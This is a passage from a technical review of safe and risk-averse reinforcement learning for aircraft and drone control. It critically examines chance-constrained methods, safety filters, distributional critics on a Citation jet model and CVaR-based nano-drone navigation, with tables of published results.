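|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-constrained actor-critic | 90.28% | 50.17 | 99.88% | 44.04 |
| Union bound with multiplier, no model | 99.72% | 31.84 | 99.43% | 29.89 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 0.18% | 196.10 | 0.18% | 196.10 |
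| Fixed penalty, weight 20 | 100.00% | 43.07 | 100.00% | 43.07 |
| Stochastic predictive control | 99.41% | 43.50 | 99.95% | 42.15 |
| Shielding (correcting each command) | 91.84% | 42.67 | 91.89% | 42.65 |

When the required probability of staying safe was 90%, the union-bound learner failed in only 0.28% of runs. If it used its whole allowance of 0.1 unsafe steps per run on average, its unsafe runs must have averaged about 36 unsafe steps out of 80, so the low failure rate could be explained by unsafe steps clustering in a few runs. The bound is probably not the only cause of the learner's low return. The same learner failed to meet the stricter limit, and it had to learn without a model, while the actor-critic had one. Predictive control and shielding also used the union bound and achieved much higher returns.

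Designers want an explicit limit because a policy's safety can be very sensitive to the weight of a fixed penalty. Doubling the weight from 10 to 20 changed the policy from almost never safe to always safe.

The actor-critic itself narrowly missed the 99.9% limit, failing 12 times per 10,000 runs when 10 failures were allowed. Peng and colleagues argue that the miss hardly matters because the threshold is only a measure of the safety level. Their argument is reasonable for a research comparison, but an applicant for airworthiness approval could not use it.

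Their 2021 method replaces the direction from the union bound with the gradient of a smoothed safety probability. It uses a steep curve to score each step close to 1 if the step is safe and close to 0 if it isn't, then multiplies the scores over the run. As the curve gets steeper, the gradient of this product approaches the true gradient, but the score also changes over a narrower band. With the car-following settings, it falls from 0.99 to 0.01 between about 3 and 12 millimetres past the limit, so only runs that enter this band contribute much to the gradient.

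For a real wheeled robot, Peng and colleagues chose a much gentler curve, which still gives a violation of 10 centimetres a score of about 0.95. The separate count of safe runs corrects for this by raising the safety weight until enough runs are safe. The robot had to have a 99% probability of keeping clear of a moving obstacle for ten seconds. It coped with five scenarios, including two with an aggressive obstacle, but five are too few to confirm that probability. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) applies a related approach to obstacle avoidance by a quadrotor, replacing hand-weighted penalties with an explicit constraint.

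### A predictive controller that corrects the policy

The methods described so far make the policy safe by the end of training, but it may fail many times before then. Those failures are harmless in a simulator, but anyone who trains on a real aircraft has to prevent them.

Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, give an early solution. Model predictive control plans a short sequence of commands with a model, carries out the first, and then plans again. Here it acts as a *safety guide* for the learner:

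1. The policy proposes a normal distribution over commands, with a mean and a spread.
2. The guide plans 15 steps ahead. It looks for the distribution closest to the proposal that keeps the probability of leaving the safe set below ε at each planned step.
3. It also requires the plan to end, with the same probability, in a *terminal set*, where some sequence of commands can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely.
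4. The quadrotor carries out a command drawn from the corrected distribution.
5. Training rewards the policy for the task and subtracts a penalty for the distance between the proposed and corrected distributions.

Because of the penalty, the policy learns to propose commands that need no correction. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective agrees with the guide in essentially every state it visits, so the designer can remove the guide after training, which saves computation. In the car-following test, predictive control took 8.2 milliseconds per command and the trained network took 0.05 milliseconds.

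The guide also needs the union bound because the safe set has several sides. The quadrotor's safe set had three, since it had to stay above a height of 0.05 and keep its tilt between −0.45 and 0.45 radians. With ε = 0.01, each side gets a third of the allowance, and the predicted average state has to stay at least 2.7 standard deviations away from it. A single side would require 2.3, so the union bound adds only a little caution.

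The experiment simulated a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with dynamics linearised about hover and a time step of 0.02 seconds. The quadrotor had to hover close to the ground and near the centre. Each episode lasted 250 steps (five seconds) unless the quadrotor hit the ground or tilted by more than 0.5 radians. The policy network had two layers of 64 neurons. During one million training steps, or about 5.6 hours of flight, the quadrotor never violated a safety limit. After training, it completed full-length episodes without the guide.

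The theory guarantees only that the expected number of unsafe states in T training steps is at most εT, which is 10,000 for this experiment. Pfrommer and colleagues reached zero by shrinking the safe sets slightly, so that the guide could still recover after an unlucky command. The limit ε applies to each step, not to the whole flight. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1% over 250 steps by the union bound, ε would have to be 0.00004, and the margin on each side would grow to 4.2 standard deviations.

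The bigger limitation is that the only randomness came from the policy's own exploration, because the model was exact and had no gusts or sensor noise. The chance constraint therefore limited the risk of trying random commands and was never tested against gusts. The linear model also leaves out the 10% of vertical thrust that a real quadrotor loses at a tilt of 0.45 radians. Finally, the reported results cover only the best five of ten training runs, chosen by average performance. Selecting runs this way is common in machine learning, but safety assessors would want to see the worst run.

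Other designs put a *safety filter* between the policy and the motors and keep it there in flight. A policy trained without the filter can conflict with it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested ways to include the filter in training, using simulations and flights of a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadrotor. They found that the policy can then learn to account for the filter, which improves performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) compares using the filter throughout training with adding it afterwards, for a Crazyflie that follows a figure of eight. Using it throughout makes training safe but usually longer.

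### Learned safeguards

A predictive guide needs a model, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, replace with a critic that estimates the probability of a future failure. A second network estimates how much a proposed command would raise or lower that probability. In the simplest version, the estimated risk after the command must not exceed a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, a command may raise an estimated risk of 0.05 by up to 0.15, but must lower an estimated risk of 0.30 by at least 0.10. An optimiser adjusts commands that break this rule, usually in a few iterations.

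On a real robot arm that picked fruit near a moving obstacle, the safeguard reduced collisions from 3.6 per episode with plain PPO to 0.24, over 50 episodes. The success rate also fell, from 86% to 62%. None of the tests involved flight.

The safeguard's reliability is limited by the accuracy of its critic, which can learn about failures only when they occur. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee failure-free training without a model. The critic also gives less weight to later failures, so the safeguard underestimates hazards that develop slowly.

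### The 2026 humanoid and drone study

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, filter the changes to the policy network instead of the commands. Let V be the failure probability minus δ, so V is negative when the limit holds. PPO proposes a change ξ to the network's parameters, and the algorithm accepts it if

a · V + ∇V · ξ + (b/2) · ‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

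where a and b are positive constants. Otherwise it uses the nearest change that satisfies the inequality. A policy well inside the limit may give up some of its margin for a better return. A policy at the limit may only make changes that are predicted to lower V.

The main theorem covers every policy produced during training. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability the violation V never rises above a small bound. If the initial policy is unsafe, V shrinks by a constant factor per update until it reaches that bound. The bound depends on the sampling error and on any systematic error in the estimates of V and its gradient. A second theorem shows that training approaches a policy whose return no small change can improve without breaking the limit, though this may not be the best policy overall.

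The safety theorem assumes that the gradient of V changes smoothly, that the steps are small, that an acceptable change exists at every update, and that each update uses enough independent flights. The last condition is far from practical for the drone, whose network has more than 131,000 parameters and went through about 4,000 updates. If no flight contributed more than 1 to any component of the gradient, estimating V and its gradient to within 0.01, with 95% confidence throughout training, would take about 64 billion flights per update. The experiment ran 8,192 parallel simulations for 24 steps each per update.

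The constants weaken the guarantee further. For the humanoid, a was 0.00002 and the step size 0.5, so the theorem guarantees only that an initial violation shrinks by 0.001% per update, or about 6% over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting task. Mestres and colleagues state that the experiments don't meet some of the assumptions and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety achieved.

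The experiments also didn't train on the probability of failure. Learning tended to stall with the failure indicator, so Mestres and colleagues used the expected count of unsafe steps, smoothed to reward keeping a distance from obstacles. They prove that limiting this count enforces the chance constraint when nothing is discounted. With discounting, the proof allows a higher failure probability than the chosen limit, δ. The drone flew 1,000-step episodes with δ = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, which raises the permitted probability by a factor of about 2,300, to 115. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this bound guarantees nothing. As with the discounted cost limits described earlier, violations late in a flight hardly count.

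In practice, the algorithm estimated the cost from 24-step segments that could start anywhere in a flight, so it didn't neglect late violations in this way. This estimate is closer to the undiscounted count, but it isn't the quantity in the theorem. It is also based on very few events, because the constraint allows only about ten unsafe steps among the 197,000 in each update.

The simulated drone had to reach a hover target that changed every five seconds while obstacles moved around it, some straight towards it. The policy issued velocity commands 100 times a second, and a conventional controller followed them. Training took 790 million steps, or about 2,200 hours of flight, and varied the drone's thrust, drag and delays. An episode counted as unsafe if the drone came within 10 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the arena. Over five training runs, the new method kept the violation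 rate low throughout and achieved about the same return as ordinary PPO, which traded safety for return. Raising PPO's safety penalties made its training unstable.

The simulated Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl under height and posture limits, with δ = 0.1. It violated these limits much less often than with plain PPO. In the squatting task, the method was safer than two established constrained algorithms. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about equally well, so the method's main advantage is that it avoids the search for the right penalty weight.

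Both policies then ran on real robots without further training. The Crazyflie avoided oncoming obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The study plots violation rates in simulation but doesn't list final values. It also doesn't report the number of hardware flights or failures, so it doesn't establish a failure probability for the real drone. Even a confirmed violation rate of 5% per ten-second episode would allow an average of 18 unsafe episodes an hour. The results are still good evidence that a policy trained this way can transfer to a real drone.

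### When the assumptions fail

All these failure probabilities depend on a model of the disturbances. Peng and colleagues estimated the uncertainty for their robot from experience rather than measuring it. Strict limits are especially sensitive to errors in such estimates. If the disturbance is normally distributed, a limit of 1% per step requires a margin of 2.3 standard deviations, and if real gusts are 50% stronger than assumed, the failure probability rises sixfold. The union bound's limit of 3.3 in a million requires a margin of 4.5 standard deviations, and the same error raises the failure probability about 400-fold, to 0.13% per step.

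A designer can instead assume a worst-case bound on the disturbance, which requires no distribution. But the guarantee ends as soon as a gust exceeds the bound, and a large bound restricts the policy everywhere. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) studies a compromise for a drone in a narrowing canyon, where the air pushed back by the walls gets stronger as the drone advances. It replaces the fixed bound with a learned model of the disturbance that is refined in flight, which is meant to allow more of the learner's commands. If the disturbance model is wrong, the policy is still cautious in the simulated conditions, but the designer no longer knows its probability of failure.

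The guarantees also assume better optimisation than training achieves. The proof that the safety guide can be removed applies to the exact optimum, found by a network that can represent any policy. It does not cover states that the trained policy never visits, and a gust can push the aircraft into one of those. The designer can still calculate how much the guide would correct an imperfectly trained policy in any given state, which at least shows where the policy is dangerous. Keeping the guide or an independent monitor on board is more cautious. The designer can also estimate the finished policy's failure probability from new flights, however it was trained.

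With a fixed horizon, the guarantee covers only the length of one episode. The earlier conversion from episodes to flight hours assumed that episodes fail independently, but successive stretches of a real flight usually don't. Each stretch starts where the last one ended, perhaps close to a limit, while training episodes start from states that the designer chose. The guarantee is also an average over those starting states, so a failure probability of 1% could mean that 2% of them lead to failure half the time and the rest never do.

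A terminal set is the best answer to this problem, because it extends the safety of a short plan indefinitely. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related idea, a base set of near-hover states well inside the limits. In simulation, a quadrotor closely followed an aggressive looping path that crossed a hard ceiling at 3 metres, but the quadrotor stayed below the ceiling. With three limits, training took about 14 hours and computing each command took 0.8 milliseconds. But finding such a set requires a model of the aircraft, and if gusts have no upper bound, no bounded set is certain to contain the aircraft.

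## Judging the published flight results of risk-averse controllers

Much of the published evidence on risk-averse flight control comes from Delft University of Technology, which has tested such controllers on a simulated business jet and a real 27.5-gram drone. The controllers usually outperformed their baselines. But risk aversion explains little of the measured gain on the jet, and even the best drone policy collided in 15% of its simulated flights through dense obstacles.

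### The Citation study of 2023

Seres and colleagues used a validated nonlinear model of a Cessna Citation II research aircraft. Each run starts in steady flight at 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second. A separate controller manages the thrust, so the learned policy commands only the elevator, ailerons and rudder, 100 times a second. Its seven inputs are the errors in pitch, roll and sideslip, the three rotation rates and the angle of attack. The simulated sensors give exact readings, but the control surfaces respond with a lag and have fixed limits. The reward weights sideslip four times as heavily as pitch or roll, so a sideslip error of 7.5° lowers the reward as much as a pitch error of 30°.

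The experiment compared three kinds of agent, with ten separate policies trained for each kind. The baseline was SAC, which has ordinary critics. The other two kinds were DSAC agents, which have distributional critics. One was risk-neutral, and the other was made risk-averse by a Wang transform. Each policy was trained for 250 episodes, or about two hours of simulated flight.

| | SAC | Risk-neutral DSAC | Risk-averse DSAC |
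|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −149 | −122 (p = 0.3) | −118 (p = 0.3) |
| Standard deviation of return | 177 | 32 (p = 0.000005) | 31 (p = 0.000005) |
| Normalised tracking error | 12.5 | 12.4 (p = 0.5) | 12.0 (p = 0.008) |

All the p-values are for comparisons with SAC. A p-value of 0.3 means that if the two algorithms were equally good, about 30% of such experiments would show a gain at least as large as the one observed.

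The 82% fall in the spread of returns must have come from the distributional critic rather than risk aversion, because the risk-neutral agents show the same fall. The risk-averse agents' average return was 21% better than SAC's, but SAC's returns varied so widely that ten agents per variant are too few to establish the difference.

The spread appears to describe differences between trained agents, not between flights of the same agent, because a standard t-test on ten agents per variant gives the same p-value of 0.3 from these averages and standard deviations. If so, the result is about reliable training, which is useful to a designer who needs most training runs to succeed. But an aircraft carries one finished policy, and its safety depends on how much that policy's flights vary. Even between agents, SAC's tracking error must have varied little in the final test, because otherwise a difference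 of 0.5 could not have reached p = 0.008.

That difference in tracking error is the only significant advantage in the table that is unique to the risk-averse agents. It is 4%, again relative to SAC. Isolating the effect of risk aversion would require testing their error of 12.0 against the risk-neutral DSAC's 12.4, and Seres and colleagues don't report that test. The risk-averse agents also learned slightly more slowly than the risk-neutral ones, with a gain in sample efficiency over SAC of 28.5%, compared with 33.9%.

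The study used only the Wang transform, so its results are not direct evidence about CVaR. The critics also had little randomness to learn from. Seres and colleagues describe no turbulence in training, so the variation in returns must have come mainly from the random pitch and roll commands, the policy's own exploration, and the missing readings of airspeed and altitude.

### One manoeuvre near the stall

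The evidence for caution comes from a separate test, in which the commanded pitch rises until the aircraft can no longer follow it. The aircraft climbs and loses airspeed, and after 60 seconds the command jumps to 45°, which the aircraft can't reach without stalling.

The risk-neutral agent pulled the elevator further, and the aircraft began to oscillate and lost altitude. The risk-averse agent held the angle of attack at about 10° and kept climbing steadily, although this left a large pitch error. A pilot would prefer the second flight, but it earned a lower return because the reward measures only tracking error.

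A risk-averse controller should behave this way, and this one did so without a stall penalty in its reward. But the result comes from one manoeuvre, flown with a perfect angle-of-attack sensor. Seres and colleagues don't report a stall rate over many starting speeds, gusts or commands. They also don't compare the agent with a conventional controller that caps the angle of attack, which would be an obvious way to get the same behaviour.

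The published explanation is that the policy avoids flying near the stall because the critic predicts widely varying returns there. Standard training doesn't guarantee that the critic will predict widely varying returns where data are missing, so another run of the same algorithm could produce a policy that pulls into the stall.

### Caution during training only

Homola, Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, continued this work on the same aircraft model. They replaced the Wang transform with a simpler adjustment. The actor maximises

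average return + μ × standard deviation of the return

with both terms calculated from the critic's quantiles. In their *conservative* variant μ starts at −1, so the actor avoids commands with uncertain outcomes. In the *risky* variant it starts at +1, so the actor seeks them out. In both, μ shrinks steadily to zero over the first 125 of 250 episodes.

Both variants therefore maximise the ordinary average in the second half of training, so the finished conservative policy is not risk-averse in the sense of earlier sections. Caution affected only which states it visited early in training, and hence what it learned from. Like the variance penalty, the adjustment also fails monotonicity.

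The published pseudo-code keeps μ at or above zero, which would remove the conservative variant's risk aversion. This is probably a misprint, since that variant behaved quite differently from plain DSAC, but anyone who repeats the work should check how the code sets μ.

Homola and colleagues also changed the training task. An episode now ends if the aircraft descends below 100 metres, pitches beyond 60° or rolls beyond 75°, and the agent loses 2 points for every remaining time step. An agent that breaks these limits after ten seconds loses 4,000 points. Tracking error subtracts at most 1 point per step, so an agent can no longer improve its score by crashing early.

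| | SAC | DSAC | Risky | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return at the end of training | −1,370 | −308 | −448 | −253 |
| Episodes needed to reach a return of −2,000 | 69 | 17 | 38 | 9 |
| Tracking error in normal flight | 23.5% | 5.95% | 9.36% | 3.95% |

The conservative variant's final return was not significantly better than DSAC's (p = 0.2), as with the average returns in 2023. Its tracking error was significantly lower, by a third (p = 0.0004). But in normal flight it settled about 2° off the commanded roll angle, and it stopped about 3° short when the command was 30°.

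The larger benefit was in training. The conservative agents stopped leaving the flight limits after about 25 episodes, while the risky agents needed about 125 and SAC needed all 250. Homola and colleagues suggest that conservative agents would therefore suit learning in flight, for example after a fault, where every failed trial is dangerous. The simulation supports the idea, but 25 episodes with occasional failures would still be far too many for an aircraft with people on board.

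SAC tracked almost as well as DSAC in the 2023 study, but its error was four times as large in the 2025 study. The test manoeuvres and training settings differed, and Homola and colleagues included agents that never learned the task properly, which they say some earlier work had left out. A percentage gain over SAC therefore depends heavily on how well SAC was trained. The comparison with risk-neutral DSAC is more informative in both studies.

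### Gusts and faults

Homola and colleagues then tested the finished policies in twelve conditions that they had not met in training. Five were new flight conditions:

- a vertical gust of 4.6 metres per second, lasting three seconds
- sensor noise at levels measured on the real aircraft
- faster flight, at 150 metres per second
- thin air, at 10,000 metres
- a 40° pitch command, to bring the aircraft close to a stall

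Seven were faults:

- ice on the wings, which reduces lift by 30% and adds drag
- a centre of gravity 25 centimetres too far aft
- a centre of gravity 25 centimetres too far forward
- ailerons that move by only 1° either way
- an elevator that moves by only 2.5° either way
- an elevator with 70% less effect
- a rudder jammed at 15°

The conservative variant had the lowest tracking error in all twelve conditions. Its advantage over DSAC was significant in every condition except the jammed rudder. The risky variant had a higher error than DSAC in all twelve.

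The conservative variant looks worse when judged by the aircraft's motion. Near the stall, DSAC oscillated most and the risky variant least, with the conservative variant in between. After faults, particularly in the control surfaces, the conservative variant was the most easily disturbed. With the rudder jammed, the risky and conservative variants both settled at a sideslip of about 10°, but only the conservative one oscillated strongly.

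Homola and colleagues suspect that the conservative variant overfits, or fits the training conditions too closely. In a recorded training run, it met extreme angles of attack less often than DSAC did, while the risky variant met them more often. An agent that avoids unfamiliar states in training has no practice when a fault or a gust pushes it into one. Any method that is cautious while it learns has this problem. Homola and colleagues propose starting with a positive μ and ending with a negative one, so that the agent explores widely at first and becomes cautious later. That seems the more sensible order for training in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

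Tracking error is also the wrong measure for the near-stall test, because a lower error there means following a dangerous 40° command more closely. In 2023 Seres and colleagues reported that their risk-averse agent did not follow such a command, which lowered its return. In 2025 Homola and colleagues reported that the conservative variant earned the highest reward in the same kind of manoeuvre. Neither group counted how often the aircraft exceeded a safe angle of attack, which an engineer would need to know.

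The tests were also short. Each variant flew ten 80-second flights in each of the thirteen conditions, including normal flight, for a total of less than three hours. Homola and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their simulation and say that a real Citation would need much broader validation, better models of the aircraft and its sensors, and further safeguards.

### Similar fault tests without a risk measure

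Zongo and Li, in *Towards Intelligent Fault-Tolerant Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, trained two risk-neutral algorithms, PPO and CEM-TD3, on the Delft model and tested them on much the same faults. CEM-TD3 evolves a population of policies and improves some of them with gradient updates. Their reward penalises high rotation rates and abrupt commands as well as tracking error.

PPO kept its tracking error at or below 2.7% in almost all conditions. In the plotted flights, the error was 2.19% in normal flight and 2.84% with a weakened elevator. CEM-TD3 had errors of 5.35% and 10.81% in the same two conditions but moved the control surfaces more smoothly. Flying with a jammed rudder remained difficult.

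These figures are better than the conservative variant's 3.95%, but they come from an easier test. The plotted flights use roll commands of roughly 10°, against 30° for Homola and colleagues. Zongo and Li also compare their best agents, while Homola and colleagues average over ten evaluations. Still, an ordinary algorithm with a carefully designed reward handled nearly all the faults. Fault tolerance on this aircraft is therefore weak evidence for risk-sensitive training unless the risk-neutral baseline was designed with the same care.

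### A nano-drone that adjusts its own risk level

In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022) tackled a different problem, in which a Crazyflie drone navigates to a goal between obstacles it has never seen. Its four laser sensors point forwards, backwards, left and right with a range of 4 metres, so it cannot detect anything between the beams.

The policy is an implicit quantile network with three layers of 512 neurons. Ten times a second it receives the drone's position, the distance to the goal and the four laser readings, and scores twelve commands (three speeds in each of four directions). The reward is 50 points for reaching the goal, −25 for a collision, −0.1 for each ordinary step, and as low as −0.75 for flying within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. The simulator is very simple. It treats the drone as a point in two dimensions that carries out each command instantly,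 and adds a small error to the laser readings. Each training episode used a random CVaR level so that the network trained on both bold and cautious flying.

In flight, the drone sets its CVaR level α from the spread of the bad half of the predicted returns. Let V be the average squared distance of those quantiles from the median. Liu and colleagues update two weights at every step by the latest change in V. These changes add up to the total change since the start, so with their settings the rule reduces to

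α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(V − V₀ − c))

where V₀ is the spread at the start and c depends on the initial weights. With c = 5, the drone starts at α = 0.99, which is practically risk-neutral. If V rises by 5, α falls to 0.55, and if V rises by 10, α falls to 0.11.

This simplification shows that the drone's caution depends on where it takes off, unless the code measures the first change from some fixed value. A drone that starts in dense clutter has a high V₀, so equally dense clutter later counts as no change, and the drone flies boldly through it. The rule also depends on the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward makes V four times as large.

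They tested each agent in 100 random environments at each of three densities. With only two obstacles, all the agents did about equally well. These are the results with twelve:

| Agent | Success | Collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (learns only averages) | 56% | 39% | 8.3 s |
| Quantile network, risk-neutral | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| Quantile network, α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| Quantile network, α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
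| Quantile network, α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| Adaptive α | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

These drone flights are better evidence for risk aversion than anything from the Citation. The distributional critic alone made no difference, since DQN and the risk-neutral network collided about equally often. Lowering α in the same trained network cut collisions from 41% to 17%, far more than chance would explain over 100 flights. The cautious drone was slower, however, and at α = 0.1 it failed to arrive within the 20-second limit on 24% of flights.

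The case for adapting α is weaker. The adaptive drone had two fewer collisions than the drone at α = 0.1 and three more successes than the one at α = 0.25, but differences that small could easily be luck. Its clearest advantage is speed, since it needed less than two thirds of the most cautious drone's time and collided about as rarely. Liu and colleagues don't report repeating the training, so the settings might also rank differently with another trained network.

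A collision rate of 15% is still very high. At an average of 11.8 seconds per flight, that is roughly one collision for every 80 seconds in the air.

### Forty-five real flights

Liu and colleagues then flew three of the agents in three 10-metre-square areas with artificial trees, boards and cylinders.

| Area | Flights per agent | Risk-neutral | α = 0.1 | Adaptive α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 collision, 10.1 s | no collisions, 14.4 s | no collisions, 12.3 s |
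| 2 | 3 | 1 collision, 12.5 s | no collisions, 16.7 s | no collisions, 13.4 s |
| 3 | 3 | 3 collisions | no collisions, 21.5 s | no collisions, 18.0 s |

The risk-neutral drone crashed on 5 of 15 flights. The adaptive drone and the one at α = 0.1 never crashed, and the adaptive drone was 15% to 20% faster than the other. The ranking matches the simulation, which is encouraging for such a crude simulator. But every flight in areas 2 and 3 began at the same point, so the three crashes in area 3 may be repeats of the same mistake. Liu and colleagues also did not fly the intermediate levels, 0.25 and 0.5, which had been faster than 0.1 in simulation and would have been a harder test for the adaptive rule.

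The network ran on a laptop, which sent velocity commands to the drone by radio, and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. The experiment therefore tested the policy's decisions, but not whether the drone could compute them and track its position on board.

In another test with a U-shaped obstacle, every agent got stuck in the corner, whatever its risk level. Liu and colleagues think the training environments rarely contained such shapes. A risk measure can only rank the outcomes the critic predicts, and here the critic had probably learned nothing useful about dead ends.

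### Later tests of the adaptive rule

*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey, reports that the adaptive drone had higher success rates than fixed policies. A retest published in November 2026 by Zhang and colleagues, whose own method appeared earlier, doesn't support this. They compared the adaptive rule with other methods on a simulated version of the same drone task and on a boat task.

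| Task and network | Best fixed level: success | Adaptive rule: success |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, ordinary quantile network | 70.2% | 68.7% |
| Drone, PAIQN | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Boat in the hardest setting, ordinary quantile network | 73.3% | 65.3% |
| Boat in the hardest setting, PAIQN | 82.7% | 72.0% |

On the drone, the adaptive rule did no better than the best fixed level, and its collision rates were almost the same. On the boat it was clearly worse, perhaps because the boat can't sense the vortices that push it. The comparison is a little unfair to the rule, since finding the best fixed level means trying them all, and on the drone the best level depended on the network (0.5 with one and 1 with the other). An adaptive rule avoids that search, but a designer can do it in simulation before the aircraft flies.

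Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that lowers α as obstacles come closer. With PAIQN, the rule gave the drone the lowest collision rate of all, 5.2%, but cut its success rate to 75.7%. That might be a good trade when avoiding collisions with people matters most.

### Landing, wind and collision avoidance

Few other recent drone studies combine a learned policy, a risk measure and a count of failures. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) uses CVaR to keep a swarm of drones away from moving obstacles, but with a planner instead of a trained policy. With CVaR calculated over the worst 10% of outcomes (a confidence level of α = 0.9), at least 95.0% of the drones survived even in the least favourable setting, but they were less efficient.

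*Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Communications* (2025) describes a simulated drone that collects data from ten ground sensors and can cross an area where it has a 10% chance of a large penalty. Over 100 test episodes, a policy with a distributional critic, trained on recorded data, spent 1% of its time in that area, compared with 10% for a policy that learned by interacting with the simulator. These figures measure exposure to a hazard, which is easier to estimate than the rate of accidents, but the experimenters chose where the dangerous area was, and finding the danger is much of the problem in real flight.

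Landing studies mostly count successes and use no risk measure. In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026), a real quadcopter landed on a platform that rose and fell by up to 70 centimetres to simulate a ship's deck at reduced scale. During training, the critic received the deck's height for the next six seconds, while the policy received only what the sensors provide in flight. The drone landed in all 51 trials, but on the first attempt in only 77% of those with motion capture and 50% of those with an onboard camera. A drone with little battery left may not get a second attempt, so the first-attempt rate is arguably more relevant to safety.

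*Robust Autonomous UAV Landing on Maritime Platforms* (2026) also reports a 100% success rate, from 15 simulated landings in three sea states, and suggests that success did not depend on how rough the sea was. Only five of those landings were in rough conditions. The vessel also had a levelling platform that kept the landing surface within 1° of horizontal more than 96% of the time, so the trials barely tested the policy on a tilting deck.

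*Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) uses a map of predicted danger to train a policy for flight among moving obstacles. The tests used six simulated corridors with obstacles moving at up to 5 metres per second. Without the map, the drone flew aggressively and came close to collisions. The study reports the smallest clearance as well as the success rate, which is good practice because a count of collisions leaves out near misses.

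A result can also depend heavily on the simulator. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) limits simulated wind to 20 metres per second. The strongest test winds average 13 to 15 metres per second, but their gusts can reach the limit, so the simulator cuts off the worst of them. The study qualifies its headline result for this reason. The force of the wind grows roughly with the square of its speed relative to the drone, so a real gust of 25 metres per second would push a hovering drone about 56% harder than the strongest simulated wind. This is especially damaging for a risk-averse policy, because CVaR averages the worst outcomes, which are the ones the limit removes.

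*Quad-LCD* (2025) includes a learned quadrotor policy as a baseline. In simulation, the policy crashed, defined as straying more than 1.5 metres from its path, on 47% of flights without motor noise and 100% with it. Because it was only a baseline, it may not have been tuned very carefully. Even so, its failures are a reason for caution about the Citation results, where the agents trained with perfect sensors.

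### The results side by side

| Study | Task | Simulator or aircraft | Risk measure | Baseline | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seres and colleagues | Attitude control | Citation model, ideal sensors | Wang transform | SAC, risk-neutral DSAC | 10 agents per variant, one near-stall manoeuvre | Spread 82% lower with or without risk aversion; risk-averse agent avoided stall oscillations |
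| Homola and colleagues | Attitude control with gusts and faults | Citation model | Standard deviation, first half of training | SAC, DSAC | 10 evaluations in each of 13 conditions | Conservative variant's error 3.95% against 5.95% for DSAC; more oscillation than risky variant |
| Zongo and Li | Attitude control with faults | Citation model | None | Published TD3 and evolutionary controllers | Best agents, about 10 conditions | PPO's error at most 2.7% in almost all conditions |
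| Liu and colleagues | Flight among obstacles | 2D simulator, real Crazyflie | CVaR, fixed or adaptive | DQN, risk-neutral network | 300 simulated and 15 real flights per agent | Adaptive against risk-neutral: 15% against 41% collisions in dense simulation, 0 against 5 in real flight |
| Zhang and colleagues | Flight among obstacles | Simulated drone | CVaR and least favourable weights | DQN, ordinary quantile network | 300 environments | Adaptive CVaR no better than best fixed level |
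| *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* | Swarm collision avoidance | Simulated swarm with planner | CVaR, worst 10% | Other CVaR levels | Range of levels and obstacle counts | 95.0% survival in worst setting |
| *Offline and Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Communications* | Data collection | Simulated drone | Distributional critic | DQN, online learning | 100 episodes | 1% of time in danger area, against 10% for online learning |
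| *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* | Landing | Real quadcopter, moving platform | None | Motion capture against camera | 51 landings | All landed; 77% and 50% on first attempt |
| *Robust Autonomous UAV Landing on Maritime Platforms* | Landing | Simulated vessel with levelling platform | None | Three sea states | 15 landings | All landed |
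| *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* | Flight among moving obstacles | Simulated corridors | Map of predicted danger | Same policy without the map | Six corridors | Near-collisions without the map |
| *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* | Flight in wind | Simulated turbulence, capped at 20 m/s | None | Conventional feedback controller | Mean winds up to 15 m/s | Learned controller degraded gradually where the conventional one failed |
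| *Quad-LCD* | Path tracking | Simulated quadrotor | None | Learned policy with and without motor noise | 100 evaluations per crash rate | 100% crashes with noise, 47% without |
| Luo and Delage | Landing | Lunar Lander benchmark | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR gradient, return capping | 10 training runs | Highest CVaR of the return |

Only the last study in the table, which uses the toy problem Lunar Lander, is known to measure its finished policies by the CVaR of their returns. The Citation and nano-drone studies all report averages, spreads or success rates instead. With twelve obstacles, Liu and colleagues report a return of 24.9 ± 12.3 for the adaptive drone and 16.3 ± 15.5 for the risk-neutral one. The adaptive drone's higher average and smaller spread suggest that its worst returns were also better, but don't prove it. Liu and colleagues could have calculated the CVaR from the same 100 flights,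 although at α = 0.05 it would have used only the worst five.
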